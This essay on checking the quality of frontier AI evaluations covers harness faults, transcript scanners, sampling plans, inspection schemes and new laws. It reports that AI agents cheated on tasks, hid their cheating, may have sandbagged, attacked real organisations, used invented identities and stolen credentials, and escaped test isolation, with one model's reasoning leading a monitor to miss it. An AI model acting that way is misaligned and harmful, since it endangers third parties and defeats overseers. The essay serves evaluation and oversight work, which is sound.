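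The AISI test is a documented failure of isolation. The agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, but in 10 of the 122 runs they took action against real people or organisations online. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused. The activity had gone on for up to three days when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents of their own. Reading transcripts afterwards would reveal such behaviour too late to prevent harm, so the main check has to be software that monitors network traffic during the run and can block it.

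Public cases of a team testing the wrong model version are hard to find. A team can also test the right model in a weakened form, because a provider may, for example, compress it to save computing power or limit how much text it can take in. Government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the EU, warned about this in *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. The network advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and investigate if the results differ substantially from published scores. For an unreleased model, evaluators would need the developer's own scores.

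Harness faults are better documented. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from many evaluators. In many tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. In one hacking test, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Staff can catch faults like these by checking that a known correct solution passes when run through the harness.

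Tasks are contaminated if the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one where o3 did. Reviewers can see such a search in the transcript, but they may see no sign that a model memorised the answer in training. To detect memorisation, a developer can compare scores on public tasks with scores on new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty.

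Scoring errors can make a result too low or too high. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an overestimate. METR estimates how long a task a model can be expected to complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes that the model had gained through unintended shortcuts. To check for both kinds of error, people grade a random sample of passes and failures without seeing the original grades.

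OpenAI cites AISI hacking tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. To find out whether elicitation was too weak, evaluators have to repeat part of the test with more effort and see whether the score goes up.

Most of the other checks depend on complete records. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its study of whether models think about cheating before they do it. The network recommends keeping the full logs of the model and any automated grader, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. A developer can test its records by asking someone outside the team to rebuild one reported score from the stored files.

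### Scanning every transcript

Nobody can read tens of thousands of transcripts, so evaluators increasingly use software to search them all and have people review what it finds. Ordinary programs can count runs that hit a time limit or contain messages such as "command not found". When a check requires judgement, evaluators give a language model a transcript and written criteria, and prompt it to classify what happened. Evaluators call both kinds of tool "scanners".

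Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show how to build a scanner for refusals in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. After their hacking tests produced unexpectedly low scores, they read some of the transcripts and found models declining steps as too dangerous or stopping halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. They therefore had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, some refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and persistent refusal.

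They compared the scanner with human labels for 400 transcripts. The scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether the model had refused at all, on a measure that combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of refusals it caught. This is probably close to the best case, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the labels.

Scanners do worse when the question is harder. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which models act as customer service agents for an airline. People judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be flawed, for instance because the official answer broke the airline's own policy. Two language models caught 23 and 24 of the flawed tasks, but also flagged 12 and 9 of the 25 sound ones. If only two of the 50 tasks had been flawed, each model would have raised about 20 false alarms at the same error rates. People therefore need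 to confirm a scanner's findings before anyone changes a score. People also disagree about which tasks are flawed. A team at Amazon checked the same tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

Evaluators can make scanners more reliable. CAISI gives several reviewer models the intended solution along with the transcript, asks each for a confidence score from 1 to 10, and reports only detections with an average score of at least 5. Dubois and colleagues have scanners cite the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. They also advise reading some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, and retesting it whenever its underlying model changes.

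Another way to test a scanner is to plant tasks that have no honest solution, so that any pass must be a fault. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks for a similar purpose, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Some leading models cheated on most of them. But AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, so evaluators should plant such tasks only where the model cannot reach real systems.

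Asking the model whether it cheated is not a good substitute. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempts at cheating, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time.

### How often checks find faults

| Test | Problem | How common | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, 13 models | Flawed tasks | 25 of 50 tasks | Average score was 20.8% with them and 40.0% without |
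| Cybench | Success by cheating | At least 0.3% of runs | Not reported |
| CAISI's internal hacking test | Success by crashing the server | At least 4.8% of runs | Not reported |
| AISI's hacking tests, five models | Attempted cheating | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | None known, after manual review |
| METR's test of GPT-5.4 | Success through shortcuts | Not reported | Estimate fell from about 13 hours to 6 |

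The airline result is the most dramatic, but it partly reflects how the score is calculated. The score is the share of tasks that a model passes five times out of five. On average, the models passed about 10 of the 50 tasks, and nearly all of these were among the 25 sound ones, so removing the flawed tasks was bound to roughly double the score, to about 40%. This does not mean that the models would have passed 40% of the flawed tasks if someone had repaired them. The scanners also looked for flaws only in failed runs, so they could not find flaws that raise scores.

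Hamin and Edelman counted successful cheating, while AISI counted attempts to cheat, many of which presumably failed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's rate for each model, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Both teams regard their figures as lower bounds because their scanners may have missed cases.

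Faults were rare in some suites but affected half the tasks in another, so a developer cannot assume a new suite is sound just because the last one was. That is a good reason to scan every suite and save human attention for the scores that matter most.

### What evaluators already recommend

The International Network advises evaluators to start with small runs and fix problems before the full run. Evaluators who refine their prompts by trial and error should use one set of tasks for this, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results from the rest. Otherwise they may report results from prompts tailored to those particular tasks. The document formally covers only automated tests that do not involve agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It does not say which checks a team with limited resources should do first.

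In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state whether a test is meant to show the most a model can do, which of two models is better, or how well safeguards hold up, because each claim needs a different harness. It then asks them to review samples in every assessment for five hazards: shortcuts, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. Sandbagging is especially hard to rule out. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might block its deployment, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

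The third document, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a reporting standard that lists 28 things a developer's report on chemical and biological tests should cover. These include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders. STREAM applies only to the report, so a badly flawed evaluation could satisfy it if the developer described the flaws.

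*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of elicitation. The paper also shows why details of the method matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in a format where the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, where the model has to pick every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1.

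A companion post, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to disclose how far people audited any automated scoring. None of these documents sets a limit on faults or specifies what should happen when a suite exceeds it, but risk-based quality management could supply both the limit and the response.

### An invented release

Suppose a developer runs six suites on a new model and collects 40,000 transcripts. It has already decided to use its strongest biological safeguards, so the two biology scores will have little effect on its decisions. It will add strong safeguards against hacking only if the model passes at least 40% of its hacking runs, and will restrict the model's use in AI research only if it passes at least 20% of its AI research runs. The developer has people read 300 transcripts, chosen at random within each suite, with more taken from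 the suites whose results could affect a decision.

| Suite | Transcripts | What the result decides | Transcripts people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 4,000 | Whether to add safeguards against hacking | 100 |
| AI research | 1,000 | Whether to restrict the model's use in AI research | 80 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 12,000 | Whether the biological safeguards are strong enough | 60 |
| Deception | 4,000 | Nothing by itself | 20 |
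| Laboratory planning | 3,000 | Little | 20 |
| Biology questions | 16,000 | Little | 20 |

Before the full run, staff test each harness with known solutions, confirm the model version, and compare a few scores with those from the team that trained the model. They block the model's access to outside systems and use software to detect attempts to reach them.

The developer also sets a tolerance limit for runs that fail for technical reasons. In earlier rounds, 1% of hacking runs failed this way, and the limit is 2%, or 80 of the 4,000. The developer bases this limit on how much scoring error it can accept when making its decision. If 2% of runs fail at random, a model that should score 40.8% will score about 40%, an error the developer is willing to accept. A trial sponsor would instead choose a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed, but that makes less sense with thousands of runs that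 share the same software.

The hacking suite has 200 tasks, and the model attempts each one 20 times. It passes 1,480 of the 4,000 runs, or 37%, which would mean no extra safeguards. But the scanner finds that 360 runs (9%) failed because of missing software, far above the limit. All 360 come from 18 tasks whose test computers lack the same package. The model passed 40.7% of the other 3,640 runs, so it might have scored above the line if the package had been installed.

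The developer should not use 40.7%, because the 18 tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. Under its plan, it reruns a suite whenever technical failures exceed the limit or any other fault could have moved the score across the line. It installs the package and repeats all 4,000 runs. The new score is 41%, and the model gets the safeguards. The developer has to set the rerun rule in advance and apply it to high scores as well as low ones. Otherwise, managers who wanted a quick release could rerun only the suites with inconvenient results.

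### What the sample of 300 finds

The scanner caught the missing package because someone had set it to look for such errors. People read the random sample mainly to find faults that nobody thought to scan for. The readers should be people who did not build or run the suite. If a transcript takes 20 minutes to read on average, the sample takes 100 hours, or two and a half days for five people. For very long transcripts, they would have to read only the beginning, the end and selected passages.

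The sampling formula gives the chance that at least one of the 300 transcripts is affected. The last column shows what that chance would be if the developer drew all 300 from the whole pool, regardless of which decisions depend on each suite.

| Fault | Transcripts affected | Chance with the planned sample | Chance with a sample from the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing package in 18 hacking tasks | 360 of 4,000 | Over 99% | 93% |
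| Grader rejects correct AI research answers that end with a blank line | 50 of 1,000 | 98% | 31% |
| Wrong answers in the key for biology questions | 160 of 16,000 | 18% | 70% |
| Agent tries to reach a real company's computers | 10 of 4,000 hacking runs | 22% | 7% |

The planned sample is much better for finding the grading fault, which could change a decision. It is much worse for finding the errors in the biology key, but those errors could not affect any decision. Neither sample is an acceptable way to look for attacks on real systems, so the developer monitors every run for them.

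The readers do not know which transcripts the scanner flagged, so their findings also test the scanner. If they find no missed faults among the 100 hacking transcripts, as many as 3% of the suite's runs (120) could still plausibly contain one. If all 120 were correct solutions that the grader had rejected, the score would be 3 points too low. A reported score of 38% would then be too close to the threshold to show whether the true score reaches it, and the developer would need a larger sample.

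### Why no sample reveals weak elicitation

Suppose the AI research harness gives the model too little time and no way to keep notes, and the model scores 12%. These limits affect all 1,000 transcripts, so any sample will include them. But readers would see a model that tries sensible things, repeats some of them and runs out of time, and a less capable model would look the same. They might suspect the time limit, but no transcript shows what the model would have done with more time, a better prompt or a tool nobody thought to provide.

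The sampling formula works only for errors that a reader can recognise. Checking more records would not reveal other errors, as with the hospital's short walking course.

The developer has to run an experiment instead. The hacking score has already led to safeguards, so raising it through better elicitation would not change that decision. The AI research score is the only reason for leaving the model unrestricted, so the developer asks a second team to spend a week trying to raise it, with its own harness and ten times the token budget. Following the International Network's advice, the team develops its methods on 35 of the suite's 50 tasks and reports results from the other 15. The score on those 15 tasks rises from 12% to 32%, well above the 20% line. The developer reruns the whole suite with the stronger harness before deciding whether to restrict the model.

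If the score had stayed at 12%, the developer would have learned less, because the result would have shown only that the second team did not find a better method in a week. Outsiders will have much longer once the model is on sale. OpenAI recommends reporting the score as a lower bound when evaluators have done as much as is feasible and performance is still improving.

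## Is a risk-based scheme a better fit than inspecting every evaluation?

The argument for managing AI evaluations the way sponsors now manage clinical trials has five premises:

1. Developers run evaluations too often for anyone independent to inspect each one.
2. The errors that matter affect a few factors that developers can identify in advance.
3. Transcripts and other central records reveal those errors.
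4. Lighter checking of everything else loses little.
5. When a developer rates a risk too low, someone independent can correct the rating.

A developer with time to inspect everything would have little reason to be selective. To inspect selectively, a developer needs to know what kinds of serious error to expect and how to detect them, and be able to tolerate missing some other errors. Outsiders matter because the developer chooses what to inspect and usually wants to release the model.

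### Are evaluations too frequent to inspect?

New models arrive quickly. In its September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic names seven Claude models from that year, starting with an early version of Opus 4.6 that it was testing in January and ending with Mythos 5.1. That is about one every five weeks, not counting an internal research model.

Outside testers get little time with each model. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that failed. An inspector who needed a week to start work would miss a week-long test entirely.

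How many inspections a developer needs depends on what counts as one evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, and nobody could inspect each of those by hand. But a GLP quality assurance unit inspects studies, not individual measurements, and the nearest thing to a study is one suite of tasks run on one version of a model. A developer that runs six suites on seven models in about eight months has 42 of these to inspect. At three working days per inspection, that takes 126 days, which is less than one full-time job. If the developer tests ten versions of each model during training, it needs 420 inspections and seven or eight inspectors, which a large AI company can afford.

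Many of these inspections would also be unnecessary, because few evaluations determine how a developer releases a model. In the hypothetical release, only three of the six evaluation suites could have changed a decision.

Digital records make some complete checks much cheaper than hospital visits, which cost about $4,300 each in the START trial. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

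However, Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the fourth incident. To check everything, a developer first needs a complete list of its evaluations. GLP units keep such a list, called a master schedule, and an AI developer could keep one whatever it decided about inspections.

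The premise is therefore weak on labour but stronger on time, because an inspection that starts after the last run will often delay a release. Inspectors could avoid much of that delay by working while the tests run, as GLP inspectors do when they watch technicians dose the animals.

### Do the serious errors fall on a few known factors?

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April 2026. These environments are automated tasks that reward a model during training, and developers build them much as they build evaluation tasks. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from rewards that a model could earn by cheating to broken tasks and misconfigured software.

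These are all familiar kinds of fault, and a list of critical factors that covered scoring, the harness and isolation would include them. But staff could not tell from the kinds of fault alone which tenth of the environments had them. This supports checking every suite for a few kinds of fault more than it supports skipping suites that seem sound. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

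A risk-based scheme covers only the factors that people think to list. Before the incidents, Anthropic had no test that used a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its limits. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain. GLP inspection does not solve this problem either, because inspectors mainly compare the work with the plan. They would pass an evaluation that gave the model too little time if the plan specified that time limit.

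### Do central records reveal them?

Comparing runs with one another cannot reveal a fault that affects them all, just as comparing hospitals cannot reveal a blood pressure cuff that reads too high everywhere. Somebody who looks for shared faults in the transcripts can find some of them, such as a missing tool. Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of its incidents, the earliest from January and the next ones from April, but nobody noticed any of them until late July.

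Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the other transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved unauthorised access. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the sample would have needed to cover about 39% of the runs, or 55,000 transcripts, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine before the runs would probably have revealed the fault within a minute.

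A transcript can also mislead the software that reads it, a problem that a trial monitor comparing two blood pressure readings does not face. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran new monitoring software, which reads models' reasoning after the event, on the incident transcripts. It caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's separate monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably.

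Central records are good evidence of what a model did, as long as someone searches all of them and does not take the model's explanations at face value. They are weaker evidence of whether the test was set up properly, so someone has to check the setup directly.

### Does lighter checking lose little?

The best evidence comes from ADAMON, which excluded the trials in its highest risk class. A developer therefore cannot cite it to justify light checks on a test of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons. A wrong release decision can also harm people who, unlike trial participants, never agreed to take part.

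Most AI evaluations have nothing to do with catastrophe, which is a good reason for light checks on routine tests. In ADAMON, more than twice as much monitoring left about as many violations uncorrected, but that result probably does not carry over to AI. Many of ADAMON's violations were impossible to correct afterwards, whereas a developer that finds a missing software package can install it and run the suite again. Close checking may therefore achieve more in AI than it did in trials.

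AI has no equivalent of ADAMON so far, but developers could run one. They would randomly assign suites to full inspection or lighter checks, and then ask an outside team to search both groups for faults large enough to change a decision. If 10% of suites had such a fault under either scheme, and the researchers would accept at most 10 percentage points more under lighter checks, each group would need about

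(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.1² = 141 suites

for an 80% chance of showing that lighter checks are no worse. The developer with 42 suite tests in eight months would take about four and a half years to reach 282, so several companies would have to pool theirs. Even then, a margin of 10 points allows the number of serious faults to double, which would be hard to defend for the most dangerous capabilities. A margin of 5 points would require about 565 suites in each group.

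### Can anyone correct a wrong risk rating?

Outsiders have already challenged some of Anthropic's assessments. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

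The terms of these reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. As a non-profit, METR can disagree in public but cannot order a company to change a rating.

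Governments have begun to acquire powers of their own.

| Law | Applies from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Public safety frameworks and reports, with penalties for breaking them |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Registration, incident reports within 72 hours, and an office that can make rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2027 | A yearly independent audit of safety practices |
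| EU AI Act | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Demands for information, and evaluations by the Commission |

SB 53 depends mostly on disclosure. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The version that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed in August 2025 had a section on independent audits. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the enacted law "foundational but limited".

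The bill could still help enforce inspections. According to a California Legislature analysis, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its framework said that someone independent would inspect certain evaluations, the developer could be penalized for skipping an inspection. A developer that made no such commitment would not face that penalty, so the provision also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

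New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), large developers must file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the office requires, and renew it every two years or after any material change. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

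None of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions inspections or audits. The state's new AI oversight office might use its rules to ask for evaluation records, but it would need staff to read them, and it had only just made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

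Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) explains. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). At one new model every five weeks, about ten could come out between two audits.

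The EU has the strongest powers. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act also lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could probably use these powers to request the transcripts behind a score, but it has no routine programme comparable to GCP inspections.

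This premise is currently the weakest of the five. If a developer underrates a risk, METR or eventually a regulator may point it out, but probably after the release. METR published its view of the July models almost four months later. In that time, a company releasing models at Anthropic's pace would have released about three more.

### The case for a fixed rule

If developers' risk ratings are hard to correct in time, there is a good argument for a rule that does not use them. Under GLP, inspectors visit a study whether or not the study director considers it risky. A manager who wants to release a model on Friday can sincerely come to see a risk as low, but would find it much harder to believe that an inspection had taken place when it had not.

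A rule to inspect every evaluation is also easier for outsiders to enforce. Anyone who reads the signed statement in a GLP report can see whether an inspection is missing, but an outsider who wants to dispute a low risk rating needs access to the evidence and the expertise to interpret it.

Inspecting every evaluation suite would also show a company whether it is worried about the right ones. If it inspects only the suites it worries about, it learns little about faults in the rest. With a year of results from every suite, it could estimate how often each kind of fault occurs and use those estimates to plan later checks.

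Still, a fixed rule guarantees some inspection, but not a thorough one. If a team has 100 hours for 40 evaluations, an even split gives each two and a half hours. If four of the 40 matter most, the team could spend 20 hours on each of those four and divide the remaining 20 hours among the other 36. A developer could also satisfy the rule by merging ten suites into one "evaluation" and inspecting it once.

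GLP's record is also mixed. Half of the laboratories in the FDA's 2024 figures had problems to correct, despite the rule. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. Under a rule to inspect everything, the inspector would still work for the company.

A hybrid would keep the fixed rule only for evaluations where a mistake could change a release decision. Someone independent of the testing team would inspect every one of these, while scans and random samples would cover the others. To identify the first group, the developer would ask whether any plausible score on an evaluation would lead to a different decision. It should write down the answers before it sees the scores. Otherwise, it could use a low score as a reason not to check whether that score was right.

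### A minor model update

A developer has trained a released model to work better with spreadsheets. The developer reruns six automated evaluation suites in two days. The new version scores 30% on hacking, compared with 31% for the old one, and a score of 40% would require stronger safeguards.

If every evaluation must be inspected, the six inspections take 18 working days of labour and delay the update by at least a day or two, even if six people start promptly and work at the same time. They would probably find some faults, but few that mattered. Under a risk-based plan, all the transcripts would be scanned and people would read a few dozen before the update was released. That is reasonable if the update is minor, but the AI Security Institute regards its own lightest, automated tests as having low accuracy, and does not yet know how often they miss something that deeper tests would find.

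Under the hybrid, someone inspects the hacking suite, because the developer is relying on it to show that the update needs no new safeguards. The inspector can do this fairly quickly by rerunning the old model in the same harness. If the old model now scores 20% instead of 31%, something in the harness has probably changed, and the new model's 30% may be too low as well. The inspector doesn't have to judge how risky the update is to do this. The rerun would not reveal a fault that had been there all along, so the inspector would also run some known solutions and read some failed transcripts.

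Both the risk-based plan and the hybrid suit this case better than six full inspections. The hybrid costs slightly more but protects against a developer that labels too much as "minor".

### A first model near a danger threshold

When a model may be close to a dangerous level of ability, most of the relevant evaluations could change the decision. The hybrid scheme then requires nearly as many inspections as the rule that every evaluation be inspected. An honestly written risk-based plan would also require close checks, so the written requirements of the three schemes would be much the same.

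A risk-based plan and the hybrid differ when the developer does not believe that the model is close to the threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows that informed people can reach different views of the same model. If the developer expects a score of 20% and the threshold is 40%, a risk-based plan may give the test only light checks, and a broken harness that produces 20% will seem to confirm the expectation. The hybrid requires an inspection anyway, because a true score of 45% would change the release.

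Inspectors need to find faults early enough for testers to fix them. With the 20 business days in the EU Code, an inspector could confirm the setup on the first day, read early transcripts during the first week and leave two weeks for repairs and reruns. If testing lasts only five days and the inspector finds a fault on the fourth, the testers can do little except add a caveat to the report. A company that adopted the hybrid without extending its testing windows would mostly document the faults in its tests more thoroughly without fixing them.

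A second team would still have to try to raise the score, as in the invented release. The hybrid with adequate time is the best of the three schemes for this model. Universal inspection is almost as good, and would be safer if the developer could not be trusted to list the decisive evaluations.

### The Anthropic cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all the tests that day, identified three incidents the next day, and published an account on 30 July. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

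In every case, Claude was trying to find a hidden flag on a fictional company's computers and had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left internet access open without either company knowing.

| Model | What it did | Did a release rest on this test? |
|---|---|---|
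| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Perhaps not, since it was an early version |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Probably |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Probably |
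| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Probably not |

The research model stopped when it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic's first judgement of the incidents was also too lenient. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after closer analysis, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also acknowledged that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. METR has since agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. A developer's own rating needs this kind of outside check, but this one depended on an invitation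 from Anthropic.

The incidents are not a fair test of a risk-based scheme, because Anthropic was not following a formal one of the kind ICH describes before they happened. They do show how such a scheme could go wrong. Anthropic later wrote that a test range containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk". A team that accepted that appearance would have put its effort elsewhere. A more careful team would have checked for an open connection even if one seemed unlikely, because it was hard to detect and could do serious harm.

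Inspecting every evaluation would have caught the fault only if the inspector had access to Irregular's environments and tested the internet connection. An inspector who only compared the paperwork with the plan would have read that the model had no internet access and checked no further. A single thorough inspection of Irregular's setup before the January test, similar to a process-based inspection under GLP, might have prevented all four incidents if the fault was already there.

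The hybrid would probably have covered the tests of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, whose hacking scores helped Anthropic choose safeguards. But it could have missed the tests of the early version of Opus 4.6 and the internal research model, because a rule about releases does not cover a test that no release depends on. These evaluations were dangerous because of what the models could do during the tests, regardless of how anyone later used the scores.

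The hybrid therefore needs a second fixed rule requiring someone to verify that the environment is sealed before any test in which a model could attack real systems. Anthropic has adopted much the same rule. Its cybersecurity evaluations should now run without internet access by default, and staff or partners should verify this before every evaluation begins. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model that cannot finish its task may look for a way out of the test environment. With the second rule, the hybrid fits frontier AI better than either a purely risk-based scheme or a full inspection of every evaluation, because it uses fixed rules where a wrong risk rating could do the most damage and lets developers check routine tests more lightly.

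Checking that a model is isolated does not help when testers deliberately give it internet access, as the AI Security Institute did in its July test. Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators on such tests to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its permitted targets. If they cannot, the test would be unsafe even after a perfect inspection.
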